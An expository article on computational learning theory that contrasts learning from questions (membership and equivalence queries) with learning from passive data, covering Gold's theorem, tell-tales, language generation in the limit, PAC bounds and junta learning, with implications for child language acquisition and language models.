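# Learning by asking and learning from text: what questions can reveal that passive data cannot

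## Learners, examples and questions, and three meanings of "no amount of text"

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a learner can work out from given information, and how much data and computing time this takes. Query learning is the part of the field where the learner can question a source that knows the answer, instead of relying on whatever examples arrive. The main ideas date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and linguists and psychologists have used them ever since in arguments about how children acquire language.

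A guessing game shows the difference between the two situations. Ann writes down a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000. Ben may ask her questions like "is it at least 500,000?", and if he halves the remaining range each time, he has the number after at most 20 questions. Carl sits in the next room, where he can overhear Ann's remarks to a friend but can't influence them. She mentions that the number is even, and later that it is bigger than her house number. A lucky remark may give the number away, or Carl may listen for a year and still have thousands of candidates.

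### What the learner receives and what it may ask

Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) divides a learning machine into a protocol, which fixes how information reaches the learner, and a procedure for deducing the answer from that information. Ben and Carl differ in protocol, though they could be equally good at deduction.

Both are trying to find an unknown thing called the target. It comes from a set of possibilities called the concept class, which the learner knows in advance. In Ann's game, we can treat the target as the set of all numbers from 1 up to hers, so the class has a million members. The number of questions Ben needs depends on the class. If Ann could have picked any set of numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, Ben would learn nothing about the other numbers from an answer about one, and he would have to ask about all million.

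Carl is a passive learner, one that receives data it did not choose. Passive data come in several forms. E. Mark Gold, whose 1967 paper began the mathematical study of language learning, treated a language as a set of strings, which are finite sequences of words or other symbols. Clark and Lappin (2011) set out his definitions in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*. A positive presentation lists only strings of the target language, in any order and with any number of repeats, as long as every string appears at least once. Gold called this "text", a technical term that has little to do with ordinary writing. A positive presentation never shows the learner a string marked as outside the language. An informant does, because it tells the learner whether each example belongs to the language. A learner with an informant is still passive if somebody else decides which example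 comes next.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gave the questions their standard forms. In a membership query, the learner picks an item and asks whether it belongs to the target. Ben's questions are membership queries, since "is it at least 500,000?" amounts to asking whether 500,000 is in the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole hypothesis and asks whether it is exactly right. The reply is either yes or a counterexample, which is an item the hypothesis classifies incorrectly. Angluin's example is poker, where the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. Asking whether a particular hand with two twos beats a particular hand with two jacks is a membership query. If the learner instead proposes that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value, that is an equivalence query, and the counterexample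 might be those same two hands.

Both kinds of query are hard for people to use. A doctor can classify an X-ray, but Angluin pointed out that the learner would first have to produce a simulated X-ray with exactly the features in question. Equivalence queries are even harder to answer, because few experts can certify an entire theory. Angluin's practical substitute is to test the hypothesis on random examples with known answers. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than 1% of cases has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 such tests.

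Questions are adaptive when the learner chooses each one based on earlier answers. A learner can also choose questions without adapting them, by fixing the whole list in advance. If Ben had to do this with "is it at least…?" questions, he would need 999,999 of them to be sure of telling every number from its neighbour. If he could ask any yes-or-no question, a fixed list of 20 would again be enough, one for each binary digit of the number.

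### Three standards of success

Identification in the limit, Gold's standard, requires the learner to settle permanently on a correct hypothesis after finitely many changes of mind, whatever order the data arrive in. The learner need not know when it has done so. Exact identification, which Angluin used for learning from queries, requires the learner to stop and name the target correctly in one guess.

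PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", goes back to Valiant and rests on a measure of error. Write f for the target, h for the learner's hypothesis and D for the probability distribution that generates the examples. Then

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x is an item drawn at random from D.

PAC learning requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the learner must do this for every target in the class, every distribution D, and any ε and δ between 0 and 1. The examples and the test both come from the same D. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest, where PAC learning no longer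 guarantees its accuracy.

The choice of standard can reverse which learner looks better on the same problem. In an example from Angluin, one marked string is hidden among the 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20. Identifying it exactly by membership and equivalence queries can take 1,048,575 questions, because each "no" rules out only one candidate. For PAC learning, Servedio gives a general bound on the number of random labelled examples that suffice, (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With ε and δ both at 1%, the bound is about 1,850. The passive learner looks better here only because the PAC standard doesn't require it to find the string. If the string turns up often, the learner will see it, and if it hardly ever turns up, a wrong guess causes almost no error.

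### Polynomial and exponential growth

Theorists usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow polynomially with the size n of the problem, which means no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth has n in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ, which doubles each time n goes up by one.

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
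| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A computer that carries out a billion steps a second takes a thousandth of a second for a million steps, 13 days for 2⁵⁰ steps, and about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰. The convention is rough, because n²⁰ is polynomial and yet larger than 2ⁿ at n = 100. But the methods that matter in practice mostly have small powers.

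A hundred yes-or-no questions can single out one of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates if each question splits the remaining candidates about evenly. Asking therefore gains Ben a great deal in the game where his questions do this, but almost nothing in the game with the marked string, where they don't.

### Three readings of the claim

"No amount of text would reveal this fact" may mean that the data leave the fact undetermined, because two possible worlds differ on it and yet produce the same data, however much anyone collects. If Ann only ever remarks on whether her number is odd or even, her remarks will be the same for 6 and 8, so Carl can never tell which it is. Ben is no better off if "is it even?" is the only question she will answer, because a question helps only when its answer differs between the two worlds. Gold's theorem about positive presentations concerns a related problem in which the complete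 infinite list does determine the language, but for some classes of languages no learner can settle on the right one every time from finite stretches of the list.

Sometimes a single example would settle the matter, but it is so rare that a learner drawing at random will almost never see it. Suppose an urn holds a billion marbles, only one of them green. A person who draws at random, putting each marble back, needs about 700 million draws for an even chance of learning that green marbles exist. Valiant used an urn to show that random draws can still teach a learner about most of the contents. If the urn holds ten types of marble, about 2,900 draws are enough, with better than 99% probability, to have seen every type except some that together make up less than 1% of the contents. That satisfies the PAC standard, but it doesn't help much if the green marble is the one that matters. Servedio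 likewise argues against demanding perfection from random examples, because ruling out very rare "corner cases" might require seeing every possible instance. Asking whether the urn holds a green marble can save hundreds of millions of draws, but the learner has to think of green first.

The remaining possibility is that the data determine the fact, but working it out takes too much computing. A handful of messages and their encrypted forms may be consistent with only one key. But if the key has 128 binary digits and the cipher has no weakness to exploit, a machine that tries a billion billion keys a second could need eleven trillion years to find it. Valiant used ciphers to argue that asking questions may not help either. Cryptographers try to build ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses messages, sees them encrypted, and uses the results to choose the next ones. If such ciphers exist,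 as most cryptographers believe, then some rules are easy to apply with the key but infeasible to learn without it, even by asking questions. Other computational barriers can be overcome by asking questions. The standard example is learning a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string and accepts or rejects it.

Proving a claim under one of these readings does not prove it under another. Servedio notes that polynomially many random examples carry enough information to learn any rule that a polynomial-size logic circuit can compute, which is a very rich class, but that finding a hypothesis that fits those examples is often a hard computational problem. So a theorem that such rules are hard to learn does not show that the examples carry too little information. The green marble is the opposite case, because whoever draws it has nothing left to compute. In the third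 case, a learner with unlimited computing power and time still could not get from "even" to 6.

Writers on language have not always kept these meanings apart. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, argue that the debate about children has focused on missing information, especially the lack of explicit correction, when the real difficulty is the computation needed to get from sentences to a grammar. Their argument depends on the disputable assumption that children hear something like a random sample of sentences, whose frequencies give indirect evidence about what is ungrammatical. The distinction between missing information and difficult computation holds whether or not they are right about which obstacle children face.

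### What is at stake

Gold was motivated from the start partly by the question of how children learn to speak, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles note in their survey. Johnson (2004) sets out the argument that many people have since built on Gold's mathematics. If children get no information about what is ungrammatical, something else must keep them from settling on too permissive a language. The likeliest candidate is an ability specific to language that they did not learn, and which must therefore be innate. A child who can ask questions might have another way to avoid this mistake, and might also need less speech to learn from. Pearl (2026), in *Building Theories of Acquisition Using Quantitative Approaches*, includes "targeted queries" by the child among the possibilities that mathematical work on acquisition has explored. Yang (2010) grants that queries to an all-knowing source greatly enlarge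 what a learner can learn, but finds the idea of such a source for children "suspect". Whether asking helps children in these ways depends largely on whether their questions resemble membership queries at all, and on how adults answer.

Language models are trained to predict the next word across huge collections of writing, and during that training they are passive learners. Whether there is a ceiling on what they can learn this way depends on the obstacle. If the writing leaves a fact undetermined, more text of the same sort will not supply it. If a rare example is missing, the model needs a larger or more carefully chosen collection. If the amount of computation required grows exponentially, there is a ceiling in practice, because no plausible increase in computing power would make much difference. Even then, the source of the data can sometimes help. Valiant suggested that complicated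 concepts might be teachable only by building them up from simpler ones, which a good teacher would have to identify, name and put in order. A well-written textbook can do that without the reader asking anything.

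## What can be learned in the limit with and without negative examples

### Gold's theorem

Gold proved in 1967 that if a class of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify all its members in the limit from positive examples alone. The regular languages, which finite automata accept, and the context-free languages, which ordinary phrase-structure grammars generate, both meet this condition, so neither class can be learned this way.

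A much smaller class shows why. Let L₁ = {a}, L₂ = {a, aa}, L₃ = {a, aa, aaa} and so on, and let L∞ be the set of all strings of a's. Suppose that some learner identifies every language in this class. An adversary who can work out the learner's guesses builds a sequence of examples like this:

1. The adversary presents the string a again and again. This is a positive presentation of L₁, so the learner must at some point guess L₁.
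2. As soon as it does, the adversary switches to aa and repeats that. The whole sequence is now a positive presentation of L₂, so the learner must at some point guess L₂.
3. The adversary then switches to aaa until the learner guesses L₃, and carries on in the same way forever.

If the learner never makes the guess expected at some stage, the adversary stays at that stage, and the learner fails on a finite language. If the learner makes every expected guess, the sequence includes every string of a's, so it is a positive presentation of L∞. The learner then fails on L∞ because it guesses L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on without settling. The same proof works for any infinite language whose strings are s₁, s₂, s₃, …, with {s₁}, {s₁, s₂} and so on as the finite languages.

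The proof holds even for a learner with unlimited memory and computing power. None of these languages is hard to learn on its own. A learner that always guesses the smallest language containing the examples so far is right about every Lₙ, and one that always guesses L∞ is right about L∞, but no learner can do both. If aaa is the longest string so far, L₃ and L∞ both fit, and a learner that wrongly picks L∞ will never see a positive example that contradicts it.

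Gold saw three ways children might learn a language despite this result. The class of possible human languages might be much smaller than the classes he studied, children might get negative evidence in a form nobody had recognised, or the order in which they hear sentences might be restricted. Later theorists worked out how much each of these would help.

### What an informant adds

With an informant, a simple method called identification by enumeration works. The learner puts the languages of the class in a numbered list and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. Any language listed before the target differs from it on at least one string, and the learner rules that language out when the string arrives with its label. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so the learner eventually reaches the target and stays there.

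In the example above, suppose the target is L₃ and the learner has L∞ at the top of its list. If the informant labels a string of seven a's as outside the language, that rules out L∞ and leaves only L₁ to L₆. Learning that aaa is in and aaaa is out then leaves only L₃. Positive examples alone would never have ruled out L∞.

Gold showed that even the primitive recursive languages are identifiable from an informant. These are the languages whose strings a program can recognise using only loops whose maximum number of repetitions is set before they start, and they include all the regular and context-free languages.

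The learner in this method doesn't ask anything, but Gold also considered learners that do. His abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, mentions "several variations" of each way of presenting a language, and the paper describes three kinds of informant. An arbitrary informant can present the strings in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. A methodical informant presents them in an order fixed in advance, for example by length and then alphabetically. A request informant lets the learner choose the strings through adaptive membership queries.

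Gold found that all three kinds of informant allow a learner to identify exactly the same classes in the limit. A learner that would ask about a string, but has only an arbitrary informant, can keep its current guess until the string comes up. Since the questioning learner settles after finitely many answers, the waiting learner settles too, though perhaps much later. Conversely, a learner that can ask questions can ask about every string in a fixed order and so get the same information a methodical informant would give.

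In the limit, the gain comes from the negative information, not from the act of asking. More recently, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an algorithm that identifies the target in any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. The learner receives a positive presentation and may ask one membership query at each step. It asks about the strings in a fixed order and guesses the first language on the list that fits the data so far. Because the order doesn't depend on the answers, an informant who went through the strings in the same order could supply the same information without being asked.

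The equivalence depends on the learner having unlimited time. If there are only two candidate languages and they differ on a single string, a learner that can ask needs one question, while a learner with an arbitrary informant may have to wait arbitrarily long to see that string. The algorithm of Bai and colleagues settles by a time that depends on the target but not on the order of the positive examples. No learner with an arbitrary informant has that guarantee.

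### When positive examples are enough

If no negative examples are available, the class has to be one in which the learner can avoid guessing too large a language. Angluin found the exact condition in 1980. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, state it this way. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of strings from L such that

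if L′ is in the class and T ⊆ L′ ⊆ L, then L′ = L.

A tell-tale for a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. A countable class is identifiable in the limit from positive examples if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale. If the learner has to be a computer program, there must be a program that lists a tell-tale for each language.

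The set {aaa} is a tell-tale for L₃, because neither L₁ nor L₂ contains aaa. It isn't a teaching set, because L₄ and L₅ also contain aaa. L∞ has no tell-tale, because the smaller language Lₙ contains every string in any finite set whose longest string has n letters. If we remove L∞ from the class, the remaining class is identifiable.

A learner using tell-tales guesses the first language on its list that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If the guess is wrong, the target still contains that tell-tale, so the target can't be a smaller language inside the guess. The target must therefore have some string outside the guess, and the learner will drop the guess when that string appears.

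Angluin's pattern languages can be learned in the limit from positive examples alone, even though many of them are infinite. The pattern 0x1x, for example, produces every string made by replacing both x's with the same non-empty string of 0s and 1s, such as 0010 and 001101. A pattern can't be longer than the strings it produces, so each string belongs to only finitely many pattern languages. To build a tell-tale for a language L, we start with any string in L. Only finitely many pattern languages strictly inside L contain that string, and for each of them we add a string of L that it lacks.

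This argument fails if x may also be replaced by nothing, because then arbitrarily long patterns can generate a short string. Mansouri and colleagues note that in that case, when the alphabet is {0, 1}, even the class of languages generated by patterns made up only of variables, like xyyx, can't be identified from positive examples. So whether Gold's obstacle arises can depend on a detail of the class that has little to do with how complicated its languages look.

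### Replacing the adversary with restricted or random data

The adversary in Gold's proof orders the examples to mislead the learner. If strings came in order of length, each skipped string would be as informative as a negative example.

Gold also showed that a learner can identify every language that any computer program can list, using positive examples alone, if their order is restricted so that a primitive recursive program computes which string to present at each step. The learner can list all such programs and guess the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. Every wrong program eventually produces a mismatch, so the learner settles on a program that generates the whole presentation, and can name the target as "the language that this program lists". This class of languages is even larger than the one Gold's informants make learnable. But it's hard to see why the order of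 ordinary speech would follow such a program.

A more natural replacement for the adversary is random sampling. James Horning's 1969 thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, assumes that each sentence is drawn independently from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which attaches a probability to each of its rules. The learner starts with a prior probability for every such grammar, generally higher for simpler ones, and looks for the grammar that is most probable given the sample. As the sample grows, the probability that the learner has a correct grammar approaches 1.

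Random sampling helps because the absence of a string becomes evidence. Suppose the learner knows that if the target is L∞, a turns up with probability 1/2, aa with probability 1/4, aaa with probability 1/8 and so on. Under L∞, each draw has a 1/8 chance of being longer than aaa, so the chance of seeing no longer string in 100 draws is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million. A learner that has seen only a, aa and aaa after 100 draws therefore has good reason to guess L₃, even without being told that aaaa is not in the language.

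But the learner has to know something about the probabilities. In *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples* (1988), Angluin separated two cases. If the true distribution comes from a suitable computable list that the learner knows, random positive examples are enough to identify any language that a program can list, with probability 1. If the distribution can be anything, the identifiable classes are the same as in Gold's setting, because a distribution can mislead the learner just as an adversary can. It can make each longer string of a's so rare that the learner will probably have settled on L₁ before aa first appears, on L₂ before aaa appears, and so on.

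In *"Ideal Learning" of Natural Language*, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi (2007) relaxed Horning's assumptions about the input. Their learner assumes only that some computable probability distribution generates it, so sentences need not be independent or come from a context-free grammar. The learner predicts what comes next using a weighted mixture of all such distributions, with more weight on those that a shorter program can compute. If the input is coded as 0s and 1s and the shortest program for the true distribution is K bits long, the expected squared errors in the learner's predictions add up to at most about 0.35K over the entire infinite input. Since this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, including those that come from expecting ungrammatical sentences.

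This learner predicts its input well, but it may never settle on one grammar. No working program could implement it, because the weighted mixture can't be computed exactly. The result shows that positive evidence can contain enough information to correct an overly permissive grammar, but not that a child or a real machine could extract that information. It still weakens the argument from Gold's theorem to innate knowledge of language, because a child doesn't have to cope with every possible order of sentences. Whether children also get negative evidence from their parents is an empirical question.

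### Generating instead of identifying

Another response to Gold is to ask less of the learner. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in their 2024 paper "Language Generation in the Limit," where the learner has to produce new strings of the language it is seeing but doesn't have to identify that language. They had language models in mind, since a model can write good sentences without anyone having extracted a correct grammar from it.

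The set-up is otherwise close to Gold's. An adversary picks a target K from a countable collection of infinite languages and presents its strings in any order. After each example, the generator outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable collection, including those for which identification is impossible.

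*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) summarizes the algorithm. At step t, the generator keeps those of the first t languages on its list that contain all the examples so far. A kept language is critical if it is a subset of every kept language before it on the list. The generator then outputs a new string from the last critical language.

This works because K eventually becomes critical. Each language before K on the list that lacks a string of K drops out once such a string appears, and the earlier languages that remain all contain K. Once K is critical, the last critical language is either K or a later language contained in K, so every string the generator outputs is valid, even though it may never identify K.

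For example, suppose the collection consists of the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number i, the set of all positive whole numbers except i. Identification is impossible because an adversary can hold back 1 until the learner guesses "everything except 1", then reveal 1 and hold back another number, and so on. Generation is still possible. If the full set is listed first and the others follow in order of their missing number, the algorithm amounts to never naming the smallest number that hasn't yet appeared. If 7 is the missing number, the generator will never name it once 1 to 6 have appeared. If no number is missing, any number the generator names is in the set.

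Some of the patterns that prevent identification are even easier to generate from. Suppose the target pattern consists only of variables, which may be replaced by nothing, and the first non-empty example is 0110. The generator can replace every 0 with 01 and output 011101. This string is valid whatever the pattern is, because making the same replacement in the strings substituted for the variables produces it. Mansouri and colleagues show that two different examples are always enough in this class (one of them might be the empty string).

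The gap can also be large in finite collections. One such collection consists of the set of all binary strings and every set that omits just one string of fewer than 20 digits. Any tell-tale for the full set must contain all 1,048,575 strings of fewer than 20 digits. A generator needs no examples, because it can output only strings of 20 digits or more, which belong to every set in the collection.

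A generator that avoids errors in this way may leave out much of the language. Charikar and Pabbaraju therefore studied exhaustive generation. If the examples stop after some point, the generator must go on to produce every string of the target not already in the examples or its earlier outputs, with only finitely many errors. This is possible exactly when the collection meets a weaker version of Angluin's condition. Under this version, a smaller language may contain the finite set T only if it leaves out at most finitely many strings of the larger one. The collection with one missing number meets this version but not Angluin's original. Some countable collections of regular languages meet neither, so requiring the whole language brings back part of Gold's obstacle.

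The basic theorem also gives no limit on how long the generator may keep making mistakes. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, replace the adversary with uniformly random positive examples and ask for a program that samples almost uniformly from the target. If computing time is unlimited, the number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of items that its members can label in every possible way. Limits on computation can greatly increase the number of mistakes. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, use a random function to construct a collection for which an unlimited generator makes no mistakes, but any generator limited to polynomially many queries to the function makes exponentially many mistakes on some targets.

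### Generating with questions

Charikar and Pabbaraju then allowed the generator to ask at each step whether one string belongs to the target language, a membership query based on Gold's request informant. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead uses queries about whether a string belongs to a given language on the list. Learning whether 12 belongs to language number 5, for example, gives no information about which language is the target.

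Generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection without questions, so Charikar and Pabbaraju looked at a stricter standard, uniform generation, in which a fixed number of distinct examples must be enough for every target in the collection and every order of presentation. They give a collection where one question makes this possible. They divide the positive whole numbers into larger and larger blocks, such as {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Each language consists of one block together with either all the negative even numbers or all the negative odd numbers. An adversary can show the generator a whole block without revealing whether the negative numbers are even or odd, and the generator then has to guess. Because there is always a larger block, no fixed number of examples is enough. But one question, whether −2 is in the language, is enough for the generator to produce correct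 numbers from then on.

Charikar and Pabbaraju also found a general measure of a collection, the generation-feedback dimension, which is finite exactly when questions allow uniform generation. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) adapts this measure to a generator that can ask only a fixed number of questions in total.

If the generator only has to succeed in the limit, a fixed number of questions adds nothing. Bai and colleagues prove this by constructing a generator that doesn't need them. It runs a copy of the generator that asks questions and answers them itself, with "yes" if the string has appeared among the examples and "no" if it hasn't. It restarts the copy whenever a new example arrives. The only possible wrong answer is a "no" for a string in the target that hasn't appeared yet, and this is corrected once the string appears. Because the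 number of questions is limited, all the answers are right after finitely many corrections. The same argument applies to identification, so a learner with at most a thousand questions still can't identify every language in Gold's example.

An unlimited supply of questions does help, but only for collections too large to put in a numbered list. Bai and colleagues combine two such collections of sets of whole numbers. A set in the upward collection contains every number from some point on, plus any other numbers at all. A set in the downward collection contains zero and every negative number, plus any other numbers at all. It's easy to generate from either collection on its own, by counting upwards or downwards. If the target may come from either, an adversary can use much the same trick as Gold's:

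1. It presents 0, 1, 2, … until the generator names a new positive number, as it must if the target is in the upward collection.
2. It leaves that number out for good, reveals −1, and continues with positive numbers higher than any mentioned so far.
3. When the generator names another new positive number, the adversary leaves that one out too and reveals −2, and so on.

The finished set contains every negative number, so it belongs to the downward collection, and the generator has made infinitely many mistakes.

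A generator that can ask questions defeats this adversary. It counts downwards from −1 and asks about each number as it goes. If the target is in the downward collection, the answer is never "no" and all the generator's outputs are valid. If an answer is "no", the target must be in the upward collection, and the generator can switch to counting upwards. An arbitrary informant would work just as well here, because the generator could wait for a negative number labelled "not in the language". The advantage therefore comes from the negative information, as it does with identification.

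The same strategy works more widely. Mansouri and colleagues report a result by Steve Hanneke and co-authors that generation with questions is possible exactly when there is a countable list of infinite sets such that every possible target contains at least one of them. The generator outputs strings from one set on the list while asking whether they are in the target, and moves to the next set when the answer is no. If the target can be any infinite set of whole numbers, no such list exists, so even unlimited questions are not enough.

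Questions also help a generator settle on one infinite set of outputs. In the collection with at most one missing number, a generator without questions can't do this for every target, because an adversary can keep changing which number seems to be missing. With questions, it can propose all the numbers while asking about 1, 2, 3 and so on, and drop the missing number if it finds one. Mansouri and colleagues prove that whenever generation with questions is possible, the generator can also settle on a fixed set.

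But a generator may never be able to confirm that its outputs are correct. Consider the set of all positive even numbers, together with the sets in which the even numbers stop at some point and all larger odd numbers follow, such as {2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, …}. A learner can identify these languages from positive examples alone. It guesses the even numbers until an odd number appears, and then the smallest odd number eventually shows where the switch happened. Now suppose the target is the set of even numbers, and a generator has checked every number up to 2,000. The switch could still come at 2,001, which would make 2,002 a mistake, and no number of further questions can rule out a later switch. Mansouri and colleagues call a generator certifiable if it can eventually establish that its current set of outputs is correct. They prove that for some collections identifiable from positive examples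 alone, no generator can do this, even with unlimited membership queries.

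## How many questions replace how many examples

### Finding a cut-off by halving

In Ann's game, we can picture a row of 1,000,000 positions with a cut-off somewhere along it. The target is every position up to the cut-off. Ben finds the cut-off in at most 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range.

Suppose Carl instead receives random positions, each labelled "in" or "out", and the same position can come up more than once. If the cut-off is at 437,218, he can't be certain of it until he has seen 437,218 labelled "in" and 437,219 labelled "out". These two labelled positions form a teaching set, because only one cut-off fits them both. Each draw has a two-in-a-million chance of being one of the two, so he waits an average of 500,000 draws for the first and another 1,000,000 for the other. He therefore needs 1,500,000 examples on average, compared with Ben's 20 questions.

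Carl needs far fewer examples if he can accept a few mistakes. Suppose he guesses that the cut-off is at the highest position he has seen labelled "in". He gets more than 1% of the positions wrong only if none of his draws fell among the last 10,000 positions before the cut-off. After 459 draws, the chance of this is less than 1%.

Ben can save labels here too. If he gets the same 459 positions without their labels, he can sort them, ask about the middle one, and keep halving the set of positions still in doubt. Nine answers are enough to work out all 459 labels. The table compares the two methods when the learner must reach the stated accuracy with 99% probability.

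| Accuracy | Random labelled examples | Questions about the same positions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 6 |
| 99% | 459 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 | 13 |
| 99.99% | 46,050 | 16 |
| exact | about 5,300,000 | 20 |

Cutting the permitted error to a tenth multiplies the number of random examples needed by ten but adds only three or four questions. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, give the general rule that, for cut-offs, the number of random examples grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and the number of questions to log(1/ε).

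### The smallest possible number of questions

No method can guarantee finding Ann's number with fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions. If a learner asks q questions, there are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, and it can make only one final guess for each sequence. If the class has more than 2^q members, two of them must produce the same answers, and the guess will be wrong for at least one. So the learner needs

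q ≥ log₂ |C|,

where |C| is the number of members in the class. In Ann's game, log₂ |C| is about 19.9. The bound holds for adaptive questions as well, and luck doesn't help much. With ten questions, the learner has at most 1,024 possible final guesses, so its chance of naming a random number between 1 and 1,000,000 is at most about 0.1%.

To get close to this bound with membership queries, a learner has to keep finding items that belong to about half of the remaining candidates. In Ann's game this is always possible, because each candidate set contains all the smaller ones. Less even splits can also work. If every question removes at least a tenth of the remaining candidates whatever the answer, 132 questions are enough for a million candidates.

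Some classes need few questions even though the early ones rule out very little. An example from Wang and Dughmi works like a catalogue with 20 volumes and 1,048,576 numbered entries in each, where the target is one entry. The learner can ask whether the target is in a given volume, or whether it is in that volume and has a 1 at a given binary digit of its entry number. A "no" about a volume may rule out only a twentieth of the candidates. But the learner knows the volume after at most 19 such questions, and the entry number after 20 more. That makes at most 39 questions for about 21 million candidates, where the lower bound is 25. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that infinite classes, by contrast, can be learned quickly only if the learner can halve the candidates every few questions.

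### One marked string

The search for one marked string is the opposite of Ann's game, because each string belongs to only one candidate. With 2ⁿ strings, the search can take 2ⁿ − 1 membership and equivalence queries, and Angluin proved that adding subset and disjointness queries doesn't help. In a subset query, the learner asks whether a given set lies entirely inside the target, and in a disjointness query, whether the two have no strings in common. Angluin assumed that the learner can ask only about sets in the class, each of which contains a single string, so all four kinds of query amount to asking whether a particular string is the marked one.

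The proof uses an adversary who hasn't yet chosen the marked string and keeps a list of the strings it could still be. Each time the learner asks about a string, the adversary replies that it isn't the marked one and crosses it off. While at least two strings remain, the replies are consistent with either being the marked one, so a learner that stops and names one could be wrong. Each question removes at most one string, so it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 questions to get the list down to one. An opponent who had chosen the marked string in advance would give the same replies if it were the last one the learner would try.

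The average case isn't much better. If n is 20 and Ann marks a string at random, a learner that asks about the strings one by one needs about 524,000 questions on average. A learner that receives random labelled strings needs 1,048,576 on average to see the marked one. So each question replaces only about two examples, and only because the learner that asks never repeats a string.

But a single superset query is enough to identify the marked string. In a superset query, the learner asks whether a given set contains the whole target, and if it doesn't, the reply must include an item of the target that the set lacks. The learner can propose a set containing any one string. If that string isn't the marked one, the reply must give the marked string as the counterexample.

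Equivalence queries become just as powerful if the learner can propose sets outside the class. It can propose the empty set, and the only possible counterexample is the marked string. Angluin describes a general version in which the learner proposes the set of all items that belong to more than half of the remaining candidates. Any counterexample rules out at least half of those candidates, so the learner needs at most about log₂ |C| questions for any finite class C, though computing the majority set is often infeasible. Even yes-or-no answers would be enough if the learner could ask whether the marked string is in a given half of the list, since it could then find the string in 20 questions.

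A richer answer can also make an impossible problem easy. *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples* (Mousawi, San Pietro and Zilles, 2026) describes a class containing the empty language and, for each number n, the language of all words with at least n letters. A learner with only membership queries can't identify every target exactly. If the target is empty, the learner gets "no" every time and must eventually stop, but the same answers would fit a language whose shortest words are longer than any it asked about. A contrastive query returns the label of the chosen word together with a word of the opposite label that is as similar as possible. If similarity is measured by length, the learner can ask about the word with no letters and get back one of the shortest words in the language, which identifies the language in one question.

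### Rules that depend on a few variables

Many problems fall between the cut-off and the marked string. Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches and a lamp that depends on only a few of the switches. Theorists call such a rule a k-junta, where k is the largest number of switches that may matter. Servedio gives an example with k = 3. If switch 1 is on, the lamp is lit when switch 375 is off, and if switch 1 is off, the lamp is lit when switch 888 is on. To make a membership query, the learner sets all 1,000 switches and looks at the lamp.

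A learner that can choose the settings can find the relevant switches by binary search:

1. It tries random settings until it has one with the lamp on and one with the lamp off.
2. It takes half of the switches on which the two settings differ and moves them, in the first setting, to their positions in the second. If the lamp stays on, the new setting replaces the first one. If the lamp goes off, the new setting replaces the second.
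3. It repeats this until the two settings differ in only one switch, which takes at most ten questions. That switch must affect the lamp.
4. It looks for two settings that agree on every relevant switch found so far but differ in their effect on the lamp, and searches again among their differences.

If three switches matter, 51 random settings have a 99% chance of including all eight combinations of their positions, which gives the learner every pair of settings it needs. The three searches add at most 30 questions, for a total of about 80.

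Asking questions saves little data here, because random examples would contain enough information almost as quickly. Any two different rules that each depend on at most three switches disagree on at least an eighth of all settings. About 220 random examples are therefore enough, with 99% probability, to rule out all but one of the 43 billion or so candidates. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) shows that the number of random examples required is generally proportional to k log n + 2^k, where n is the total number of variables and k is the number the rule depends on. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, prove a lower bound of the same form for learners that ask questions.

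Asking questions saves computing time. The learner with random examples has to work out which switches matter, and the obvious method is to try every possible set of k switches. With three relevant switches there are about 166 million sets, which a computer can check quickly. With ten there are 2.6 × 10²³, and checking a billion a second would take more than eight million years. Binary search would need about 12,000 questions and very little computation.

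Checking the switches one at a time doesn't always work. Suppose the lamp is lit whenever an odd number of the ten relevant switches are on. In random data, the lamp is lit half the time whatever the position of any one relevant switch, or even any nine of the ten. But if turning a switch on can never turn the lamp off, each relevant switch is correlated with the lamp. Servedio notes that fast learning is then possible from random examples in which all settings are equally likely.

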